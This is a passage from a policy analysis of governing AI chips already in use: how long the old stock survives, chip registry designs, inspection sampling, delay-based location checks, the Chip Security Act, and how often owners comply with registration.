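A cohort here means all the chips sold in one year. Suppose that every chip sold from 1 January 2027 is governed, and that the existing stock is then 54 million H100-equivalents, the extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures. If total capacity doubles every year and no chip ever retires, the total is eight times as large after three years and the old chips make up one eighth of it. All 54 million H100-equivalents are still running. In general:

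old chips' share after *t* years = fraction of old capacity still working ÷ (yearly growth factor)^*t*

A more realistic model would have every chip in a cohort work until it is four years old, then retire the cohort at a steady rate until the last chip goes at eight. The average life is then six years, the upper end of what most cloud companies assume. Some in the industry would call these lifetimes too short. Multiplayer.it reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that what people used to consider a four-year cycle is probably eight years or more.

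How fast the stock shrinks also depends on its age. Because sales have grown so fast, about 63% of the capacity at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old, and another 25% will be between one and two years old. The model treats all of the remaining 12% as 2024 purchases.

The table shows what happens at three growth rates. The slowest, 1.65-fold a year, is an assumption that Forecasting AI Futures took from the *AI 2027* compute forecast. The fastest assumes additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently.

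| End of | Old capacity still working (million H100-equivalents) | Share if total grows 1.65-fold a year | Share if total doubles yearly | Share if additions grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 54 | 61% | 50% | 39% |
| 2029 | 50 | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| 2031 | 27 | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2033 | 4 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The fastest growth case is unlikely to last, since manufacturers would have to ship almost 16 times as much capacity in 2029 as in 2026. But growth changes only old capacity's share of the total, and the amount still working is the same in every case. At the end of 2029, that amount would be enough for 500 clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The 4 million H100-equivalents left in 2033 would still be enough for 40.

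The result depends heavily on how long chips are assumed to last. The old stock remaining at the end of 2029 could be anywhere from zero, if every chip left service after exactly three years, to all 54 million, if none did. The investors' disagreement about depreciation is therefore also about how many old chips governments would have to deal with.

The model can also be used to test a programme's additionality, the part of its result that would not have happened anyway. In the model, about 4 million H100-equivalents retire by the end of 2029 without any policy. A government that announced it had scrapped 4 million by then would need to show that the chips had years of use left, because otherwise the programme might have changed nothing.

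Forecasting AI Futures estimates how long new production would take to equal the capacity that large data centres had when governed chips arrived. If total capacity grows 1.65-fold a year, this takes about 1.4 years, which is the time the total takes to double. The estimate rises to three to five years after allowing for slower manufacturing, delivery and installation. However, this is only the time needed to make replacements, and the old chips will remain unless somebody removes them.

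### Does the share matter, or the amount?

A falling share is reassuring only if a chip's danger depends on how it compares with everyone else's chips. The main reason to doubt this is that algorithms are improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 4,400 in three years, or about 17,000 at the slow end of the range. The old stock would lose 8% of its capacity over those three years, but each remaining chip could do much more.

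The same problem affects fixed limits on training. In the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and acknowledge that models trained at that limit will become more capable over time. The university's 64 H100s would need about 15 months to perform 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms kept improving at Epoch's central rate for three years, the same chips could match that run's result in about 20 days.

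The opposing argument is that the most capable models will outgrow old hardware. Developers keep building larger clusters from faster chips, so a cluster of H100s that could train a leading model in 2024 may be far behind in 2029. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per second on frontier workloads as H100-generation chips did a year earlier. That comparison is about running models and includes a year of software improvements, so it overstates the hardware's advantage. SemiAnalysis' rental analysis finds that H100s can still offer the best value for some training.

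The argument that old chips will be outgrown works best for domestic oversight, where a regulator can mostly ignore chips that are too slow and scattered to compete. It works badly for a treaty that caps training, because the cap would keep old chips close to the most powerful hardware anyone may use for training, while research that continued despite the treaty would make them more useful. It also fails for any capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, however far ahead the leading models are, such as helping someone design a biological weapon.

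The ungoverned share can also differ widely between countries. New governed chips reduce a country's ungoverned share only if that country buys them. If export controls kept them out of China, the smuggled H100s there would become a smaller part of the local total only as Chinese manufacturers added their own chips, which would be ungoverned unless China agreed otherwise. Restrictions on new chips might also make old ones more attractive to people who want to avoid monitoring. They would pay more for ungoverned chips and keep them running longer, so old chips would be retired more slowly than the model assumes.

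### What each year of delay adds

If capacity doubles every year, introducing governed chips in January 2028 instead of 2027 would leave 108 million H100-equivalents ungoverned instead of 54 million, and waiting until 2029 would leave 216 million. Even at 1.65-fold annual growth, the 2029 figure would be about 147 million. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes it more likely that hardware will spread and that the supply chain will become less concentrated, so the later stock could also be harder to find.

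Forecasting AI Futures gives 2029 as the earliest feasible date for fully tamper-proof designs, so a start that year would be optimistic. With a 2029 start, the last ungoverned chips would keep working until the end of 2036 under the retirement curve above.

Governments could reduce the build-up by accepting weaker mechanisms sooner. Forecasting AI Futures expects basic location checks and firmware licensing to take months rather than years to develop, and suggests moving to tamper-evident and then tamper-proof hardware as each becomes available. Chips sold with the basic mechanisms might count as governed for catching smugglers, but probably not for a treaty between rival states, because governments would have physical access to the chips.

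## How would a registry of existing chips work?

A registry of new chips can start from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, but a registry of existing chips also needs declarations from their current holders, because the manufacturer's list shows which chips should exist but not where they went. Most published designs describe only registration that starts at the factory.

### Which proposals reach chips already sold?

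The most detailed factory-based design is the chip-owner directory that Shavit proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A group of governments would monitor the plants that make advanced chips and follow each wafer through cutting and packaging. The directory would record each finished chip's owner on delivery. If a wafer or an unfinished chip went missing, its last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and damage, although Shavit might exempt individuals who hold only a small fraction of the chips. He suggests looking for unregistered chips by inspecting data centres that governments can detect in other ways.

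Balwit, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed a similar list in the magazine Asterisk. It would use the numbers manufacturers already put on their chips, so it wouldn't need new hardware and could in principle include chips that have already been sold. But she doesn't explain how a government would learn who holds a chip sold three years ago.

Other designs more clearly apply to future chips. Sastry and colleagues limit theirs to new chips, with makers, sellers and resellers reporting each transfer to a ledger that auditors can check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers report their production and sales, and that a second database track each chip from manufacture, including its owner, location and declared purpose. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*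 (Cheng, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, considers combining registration by manufacturers with a duty to report transfers. If that duty applied to older chips, they would be registered at their next sale, so the registry would miss chips that were never resold, such as those in servers a university kept until they broke.

Under the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to give an international technical body a register of every existing cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers "where available". Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days. A separate article of the agreement covers tracking new chips from the factory.

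The United States also came close to having a register of existing clusters, though only of very large ones. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on reporting large training runs, also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any large cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a standing version of this duty. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have filed quarterly reports and answered the bureau's follow-up questions. The legal basis was the order and the Defense Production Act. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024),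 the order had required the Commerce Department to collect the information under that act.

Because the duty covered possession, it would have applied to clusters that companies had built before the rule existed. However, a cluster's total computing power doesn't identify the individual chips in it. The order's threshold for clusters was 10^20 FLOP per second, which Al Ramiah and colleagues note is a common figure in regulatory proposals. Reaching it would take about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, more than 1,500 times as many as the university with 64 H100s owns.

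In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) criticised computing thresholds. Sastry and colleagues partly agree, since they consider computing power a good rough guide to the risk of the most capable general-purpose models but not of some specialised ones. This criticism matters less for a registry, which counts hardware and doesn't judge models. The order was revoked in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the bureau doesn't appear to have issued one since. The Chip Security Act instead requires companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*.

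| Design | What it lists | Who reports | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip and its owner | Factories, then owners | Only if inspectors find them |
| Asterisk essay | Each chip and its owner | Left open | Possible, but with no way to find owners |
| Sastry and colleagues | Transfers of new chips | Makers, sellers, resellers | No |
| Convergence Analysis | Chips made and transferred | Makers, then owners | At the next sale, if the law covers them |
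| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Each chip, its owner, place and purpose | Makers, then holders | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Governments | Yes |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024 | Very large clusters | American companies | Yes |

### Chip, server or cluster?

The right unit to register depends on what the registry is for. A regulator who wants to know which companies can train the largest models needs only a list of clusters, but an investigator who has seized a smuggled H100 needs to look up that particular chip.

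Listing whole servers would be a compromise, and would cut the university's declaration from 64 lines to eight. But a technician can move an H100 from one server to another, or replace it with a broken one, without changing the list. A more reliable entry would give the numbers of the server and the eight chips inside it. Inspectors could then count servers quickly and open a few to check the chips.

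A threshold also has to specify more than a number of chips. Two ordinary H100 servers hold exactly 16 chips, which is within the limit in the MIRI draft, but a third in the same building would make them a registrable cluster. The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 computes at the same speed as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s exceed that limit. Machines in separate buildings count together if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on the same job. The university has four times the permitted amount and would have to register.

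Chips below the threshold stay off the register. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale, and Scher and colleagues expect few to remain unaccounted for once every cluster is registered, but this is a guess. If 5,000 owners had two H100 servers each, they would hold 80,000 chips that no government had to declare. The draft forbids owners to split up a cluster to avoid registration, but it may be hard to distinguish such a split from an ordinary sale.

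Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest sites. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to comply, and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days. This would let inspectors begin where the most computing power is, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give governments more opportunity to hide chips.

### Who has to report?

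Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the American government could register production by working with only two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. That figure leaves out chips that companies design mainly for themselves. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google's designs alone made up between 15% and 22% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Google would be easy to add, though, since it knows where most of its chips are.

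After the first sale, the owner and the data centre operator each have part of the information a registry needs, so a law could require both to report. At the Stargate site in Texas, where Oracle reportedly buys the chips and other companies own the buildings, Oracle would declare which chips it owns and where they are, and the operator would declare whose machines are in the building. A chip that appeared in only one report would need to be explained. If a university keeps its own servers in its own basement, there would be no second report to compare with its declaration.

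Neither report would show who is using rented chips. To learn that, a regulator would also need reports from cloud companies on their largest customers, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as a separate measure.

Foreign owners would be harder to compel to report their chips. The United States already makes American organisations report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for enforcing such reports on a sale between two foreign organisations. It suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. An owner who refused to report could lose access to future chips. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object to this as American overreach.

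The threat would also work only on owners who want to keep buying American chips. The US licensing policy for exporting H200s to China requires exporters and final recipients to describe their customer checks and physical security, and to list remote customers in countries of concern. But IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that the bureau will have "almost zero leverage" once the chips are in China, because enforcement will depend on Chinese companies. It would have even less over the owner of a smuggled H100, who never agreed to any conditions.

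### Tying a number to a chip

Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip. Shavit notes that both software and an inspector can read this number, and Balwit considers it relatively hard to remove. But an owner who has secretly sold a chip can keep declaring its number, and can alter the software that reports it if someone checks remotely.

A secret key inside the chip is harder to fake than a serial number. The registry sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the registry checks the signature against a matching public key from the manufacturer. Knowing the serial number doesn't help anyone produce the signature. The H100 has such a key, which customers can use to confirm that they are running on genuine hardware, but some older chips may offer only a serial number. Sastry and colleagues also mention physically unclonable functions, which identify a chip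 by tiny irregularities from its manufacture. They regard the cost of adding identifiers as an open question, but owners couldn't add the necessary circuits to a finished chip.

A valid signature proves that the chip exists and still works, but proving that it is in the declared building requires separate evidence.

Physical checks can fill some of the gap. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector visits the data centre or the owner sends the server to a neutral site, after removing any storage that holds sensitive data. The inspector begins by comparing the chip's number with the directory. A random sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If a share *q* of an owner's registered chips is missing, the chance that *s* random checks find nothing wrong is about (1 − *q*)^*s*. To catch at least one missing chip with probability *p*, the inspector therefore needs:

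*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

If 1% of the registered chips are missing, an inspector who checks about 230 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. The number of checks needed is nearly the same for an owner with 50,000 chips as for one with 5 million. If only 0.1% are missing, the inspector needs about 2,300 checks. But the inspector draws the sample from the registry, so even if every sampled chip is present, the owner may have other chips that were never registered.

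### One server changes hands

Suppose the university sells one of its eight servers to a dealer, who repairs it and sells it to a small company. Nvidia's records show that the server's eight chips went to a server maker in 2023. The server maker's invoice names a distributor, and the distributor's invoice names the university. None of them had to report these sales to a government at the time. When registration begins, the university declares the chips' numbers and the registry compares them with Nvidia's list. If somebody else has already declared one of those numbers, at least one of the two declarations is wrong.

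Under the MIRI draft, the government would have to notify the international body at least 14 days before the server left the campus. The body would have to approve the sale, with a presumption of approval if the buyer was in a member country, and inspectors could watch the handover. In an emergency, the owner could move the server first and the government could notify the body afterwards.

It would be safer for the registry to keep the chips in the seller's name until a buyer with a verified identity confirmed their arrival. If sellers could report sales by themselves, a dishonest owner could name a buyer who didn't exist. The rule would also give the university a good reason to make sure that the dealer registered. The dealer could confirm arrival by checking the numbers, leaving the signature test to the company that eventually switches the server on.

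In the workshop, the dealer finds a dead chip and replaces it with one from another machine. The registry now has to show that the server holds seven of its old chips and one new one, and that the broken chip is on a shelf. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until the international body certifies its destruction, and the dealer couldn't sell the chip's parts without permission. This prevents owners from writing off good chips as scrap, but the dealer has to store and account for useless hardware.

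Repairs at large sites would regularly make registry entries out of date. Meta recorded about 8 faults per 100 chips a year while training Llama 3. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 2,000 faults between quarterly updates. Even if only a tenth required a new chip, 200 entries would be out of date. Shavit thinks data centre operators are well suited to reporting such changes, and they could probably do it automatically. He would reserve investigations for the rare case where one owner reports that many chips have been lost or destroyed.

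The small company ends up with eight H100s, half the MIRI threshold, so the server no longer belongs to a registered cluster. The notice of the sale might be the server's last official record. A chip-by-chip directory like Shavit's would keep listing it under the new owner. If the company then sold it abroad without telling anyone, an investigator who later found the chips could at least trace them to the last declared holder.

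### Trade secrets and spies

Cloud companies treat the number of chips they own as a commercial secret, because it shows how much they can sell and how fast they are growing. Competitors would learn much more from a quarterly list than they do from annual accounts. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator who collected reports on large-scale computing would become an unusually attractive target for espionage. Staff who left the regulator for a competing cloud company could also take what they had learned with them.

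Their warning is mainly about reports on how companies use their chips, and a registry can leave that out. It has to record that Microsoft has a certain chip in a certain building, but not which model the chip is training. By this standard, Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for too much, because their database would include each chip's declared purpose. That information would make a leak more harmful, and inspectors would find it difficult to check.

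Addresses are harder to leave out. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips in known facilities, where governments could more easily watch and disable them. But a country that feared an attack could see a register of addresses as a list of targets. The largest data centres are already well known, so registering them would give away little, but a foreign intelligence service could learn a good deal from a list of small sites. Rival governments have accepted this kind of risk before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed under the START I treaty of 1991 to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons sites, and they kept that agreement classified.

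Owners could also keep the detailed list themselves and give the registry only a hash of each line. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and adding a secret random number to each line would stop outsiders from guessing the contents. When an inspector picked a line, the owner would reveal it and show that it matched the code. Shavit proposes using hashes in a similar way to protect the records of training runs. But customs officers who seized a smuggled chip couldn't look up its owner, and nobody would notice if two owners declared the same chip. Hashes would therefore suit a treaty between rivals better than a registry meant to catch smugglers.

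### What would it cost?

Registration should be cheap for most owners. A technician could collect the university's 64 numbers with a short program, and the first declaration and later updates might take a week of work a year. At an assumed $75 an hour, that is $3,000, compared with about $210,000 a year to run the chips.

Inspections would cost more. Shavit estimated how many inspectors the world would need to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 people if each checked 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

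In Shavit's formula, the number of checks rises in proportion to total computing capacity. His 10 million chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s, so a stock equivalent to 54 million H100s, the extrapolated total for the end of 2026, would require about 420 inspectors. At $250,000 each per year, they would cost about $105 million a year, roughly the price of 3,500 H100s at $30,000 each.

Shavit's estimate of the number of inspectors needed may be much too low for a treaty covering existing chips. It relies on chips that regularly save evidence of the model they are training. Existing chips would need new firmware to do this, if they could do it at all. The training limit in the MIRI draft is also a tenth of the size he assumed. Catching runs that small takes about ten times as many checks, which would require more than 4,000 inspectors.

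A national registry that only checked serial numbers would need far fewer people, but it would still need funding. Convergence Analysis described the Bureau of Industry and Security as severely underfunded in 2024 and doubted that the bureau could enforce registration without more money from Congress.

A refundable deposit could encourage owners of new chips to keep their registry entries accurate. Nobody paid a deposit on the chips already in use, so a government would have to fund the same incentive itself. A reward of $100 per chip for the 11 million or more physical chips in use at the end of 2025 would cost at least $1.1 billion.

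### Could a registry lead to confiscation?

Owners might reasonably worry that a list of their chips will later help someone take them away. Convergence Analysis says registration would make it easier to introduce future limits on an organisation's computing power, and presents this as a benefit. Balwit lists confiscating chips as a possible penalty for training runs that break the rules. The MIRI draft sets the same deadline for submitting the register and for moving clusters into monitored facilities. The university would therefore be declaring 64 chips that it could no longer keep in an unmonitored basement. It would still own them, but could use them only remotely.

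Legislators could promise not to use the registry for seizures, require compensation if they broke that promise, and delete entries once chips became too old to matter. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies governments control. These measures would not bind a future legislature, and owners who distrust the promise may not register.

Collecting less information would be a more convincing reassurance. A registry for catching smugglers could require small owners to report only when they sold something. The university would report nothing while its servers stayed in the basement. When it sold one, both it and the dealer would report that server's eight serial numbers. A treaty that capped training would need more reporting, because its members would also want to know about the seven servers the university kept.

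## Can the location of chips already in use be checked?

Software can check roughly where many existing chips are, including the H100, without new hardware. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its built-in secret key and returns the signature, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

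maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server testing it. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner with a dedicated microwave link, which carries signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, could raise the limit to almost 1,500 km.

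Suppose a landmark in Singapore asks a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur for a signature and gets a correct one within 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, because a signal couldn't travel there and back in that time.

A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls delay "one-sided evidence", because an owner can add delay but can't remove the time the signal needs to travel. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to answer could be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection. The regulator therefore has to ask for a fast reply, measured from a landmark near the registered address, and treat the location as unconfirmed until one arrives.

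Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be inside every circle. O'Gara and colleagues also describe methods that use past measurements from each landmark to calculate the most likely location. These can be more precise, but an owner could make the result less accurate by adding delay to some replies.

### Which chips can answer, and how accurately?

Current location checks identify a chip by the keys in Nvidia's Confidential Compute security system (Tee and Happel, 2026, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*). The H100's generation and Blackwell chips both have these keys, but older chips need another form of identification.

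*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tests a method that recognises a chip by its physical characteristics and needs no key from the manufacturer. The method located a Blackwell B200 to within 79 km and a V100, a chip from 2017, to within 298 km. The V100's result was less precise because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Hong Kong or neighbouring Shenzhen. It also can't show whether the university's 64 H100s are still in the registered basement or in a warehouse across town. Every millisecond of delay that the regulator can't explain adds 100 km to the circle's radius. Distinguishing buildings 10 km apart would therefore take a nearby landmark and timing accurate to about a tenth of a millisecond.

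Tee and Happel warn that a well-equipped owner could also extract the key using a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. The owner could then ship the chip to China and leave a small computer with the key in Malaysia to answer the landmarks. Doing this for thousands of chips would probably be too laborious for most smugglers, but a government trying to evade a treaty might think it worthwhile.

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint. The chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. In a test on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But 24 chips are very few compared with the millions in use. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, which a landmark has to subtract before calculating the distance. An owner who made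 the chip run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km.

Their design also records fingerprints before the chips are sold. For chips already sold, an inspector would have to be present at the first measurement, because the owner could otherwise register the fingerprint of a different chip.

### What a correct reply leaves open

Even a correct reply to a location check doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. Nvidia has asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). But a chip in Malaysia would give the same signature whoever was renting it, so checking whether a cloud company kept to that limit would require an audit of its customers.

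The check also misses chips that are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate it as highly effective and not invasive, but say it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They suggest using it continuously and, when something looks wrong, sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour.

Inspections also have weaknesses. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real machines had gone to China. A delay check would probably have exposed this if someone had required those servers to answer one, because a dummy can't sign a random number and the real chips would have been too far away to answer in time.

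### What if the owner refuses?

The main limit on checking the location of chips already in use is that owners can refuse, because the chips work normally without responding to a location check. An owner can decline to install the location-checking software, block its messages or disconnect the server from the internet.

A chip can also go silent for innocent reasons. It may be broken, or a university may keep its medical servers off the internet to protect patient records. If chips develop faults as often as Meta's did during the Llama 3 training run, and each fault takes a chip offline for a week, about 1,500 out of every million chips will be silent on any given day. Investigating all of them would waste time, so it would make more sense to send someone when thousands of chips at one site go silent together.

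Owners can also decline firmware updates that would stop a chip after several missed checks. Replacing or adding hardware would be slower, and the owner would still have to hand over the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would take one to two years to develop, plus a year for mass production and retrofitting existing chips.

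The alternative is to penalize owners who refuse location checks. Withholding updates and technical support would put little pressure on them, and a smuggler might copy updates from another customer. Threatening to withdraw the warranty would matter more to a large operator, whose chips break regularly. However, Nvidia or the server maker may have no right to change the warranty on a machine it has already sold. Warranties also expire, and smuggled chips probably have no usable warranty.

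Control over access to new chips is a better way to influence buyers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, which is under investigation for smuggling, after Nvidia couldn't carry out some inspections. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports him saying Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips. Cutting off sales hurts a company that wants to expand, but it doesn't show where the company's existing chips are.

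The US government could apply the same pressure through export licences. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) explains that American export law applies to the hardware "in perpetuity", so foreign data centres can be liable for restricted chips they host. The Bureau of Industry and Security could refuse a company its next licence until the company's existing chips responded to a location check. As with registration, this would only put pressure on owners who want more American chips.

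### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can locate chips, though it is mainly a tool for managing data centres. Using it was voluntary when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. Infobae reported in early November 2026 that cloud companies in South-East Asia would have to enrol their chips to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferential access to new chips. But by default the software does not share a chip's location with Nvidia or the American government.

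On 30 November Nvidia went further, announcing that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use the software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the software will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect some sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

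Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of the 7 million Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

The software runs on chips already installed. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* quotes a scientist at Lambda, an American cloud company, who says his team uses it on H100-generation and Blackwell chips, although he is talking about finding faults, not checking location. It is unclear whether foreign neoclouds must enrol every chip they own or only those they buy from now on. Requiring them to enrol every chip would make the policy far more useful, because otherwise a company could enrol its new chips and send the old ones to China. Either way, the policy leaves out universities and businesses that run their own servers.

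### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks like these for exported chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025 with Bill Foster and other members of both parties. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also directed the department to study ways to check what chips were computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work.

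Congress has since weakened the Chip Security Act. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and allowed exporters to use audits instead of software. Huizenga also drafted an amendment to the previous defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but the act did not become law.

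The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate's version of the new defence bill included the act, although the White House had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed, agreed on 3 December. Eastland reports that the negotiations had changed the act only minimally, but the final text was still unpublished.

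The most detailed recent proposal for location checks is Huizenga's June amendment to the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule, so if the bill became law in December 2026, the rule would be due by December 2027. Exporters could comply through delay checks, regular audits, or certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips. Because audits count, even a chip without a secret key could comply. The rule could also require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs, so owners of covered chips could no longer ignore delay checks without consequences.

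For chips sold before the rule, the duty would begin only when somebody exports them, or when somebody in a foreign country transfers them to someone else there or changes their use. The table applies the June text and Nvidia's announcement to an H100 bought in 2023.

| What happens to the chip | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the university's basement in Ohio | No | No |
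| Stays with a neocloud in Malaysia | Unclear | No |
| Goes from Ohio to a buyer in Brazil | Only if the buyer is a neocloud | Yes |
| Changes owners within Malaysia | Only if the buyer is a neocloud | Yes |
| Is already in China illegally | No | On paper, at its next sale |

One clause of the June text might extend to chips exported years ago, because it lets the Commerce Department verify the location of a chip that "has been exported" and keep a record of its user. But the power to demand information for that record applies to people involved with chips "being exported" or transferred. The department might therefore be able to list an old chip in Malaysia but not make its owner report it.

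### Nvidia's objections and the sponsors' replies

Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds, saying in August 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). In response, the bill's sponsors specified in the June text that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that stops a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware. This protects customers from a remote shutdown but leaves the government without a technical way to stop a chip that does not respond.

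The industry has also argued that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). When he introduced the bill, Foster had already said that the technical tools exist, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Nvidia has since strengthened his case by requiring customers to use such a tool. But running it on 100,000 chips whose owners mostly cooperate doesn't show how well it works against smugglers.

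At the December hearing, Huang blamed smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to track, with chips reaching China through "our customers' customers' customer". That is a good reason not to rely on invoices, but a weaker argument against delay checks, because a chip can respond to a landmark no matter how many companies have resold it.

In the Townhall article, a former congressman says he fears the act will push AI customers to Huawei. He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. FDD Action (2026), which supports the act, quotes an estimate that American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, so customers who switched would lose a lot of computing power. The June text also lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they place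 an undue burden on American competitiveness. According to the original bill, better tracking could allow faster and larger shipments to allies.

Extending the duty to every chip already abroad would strengthen the commercial objection. The buyers of those chips can't cancel their purchases, but they would learn that the US government may add conditions after a sale, and could take that into account when choosing their next supplier.

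## How many owners comply when they must register goods they already own?

American gun owners have mostly ignored laws requiring them to register weapons they already had, and compliance is usually estimated at below 10%. Small companies did better under a recent federal law on business ownership, though probably fewer than half filed on time. There is no good measurement of compliance among large audited companies, which own most AI chips, so the rate that matters most for a chip registry has to be assumed.

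A compliance rate is the number of items registered divided by the number that should have been. Governments usually know the first number exactly, but the second is an estimate, which in the gun cases often comes from people who oppose the law.

New York, Connecticut and Illinois banned sales of what they call assault weapons, mostly semi-automatic rifles with military-style features, but let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them. In 2023 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) required owners to register many large pistols fitted with a "stabilizing brace", which can let people fire them from the shoulder. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies, including those founded long before the law, to tell the Treasury who owns or controls them.

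| Scheme and deadline | Registered | Estimated number owed | Who estimated it | Implied rate | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, April 2014 | 44,485 weapons, 23,847 owners | Up to 1 million | Gun industry | 2–4% | Four years in prison |
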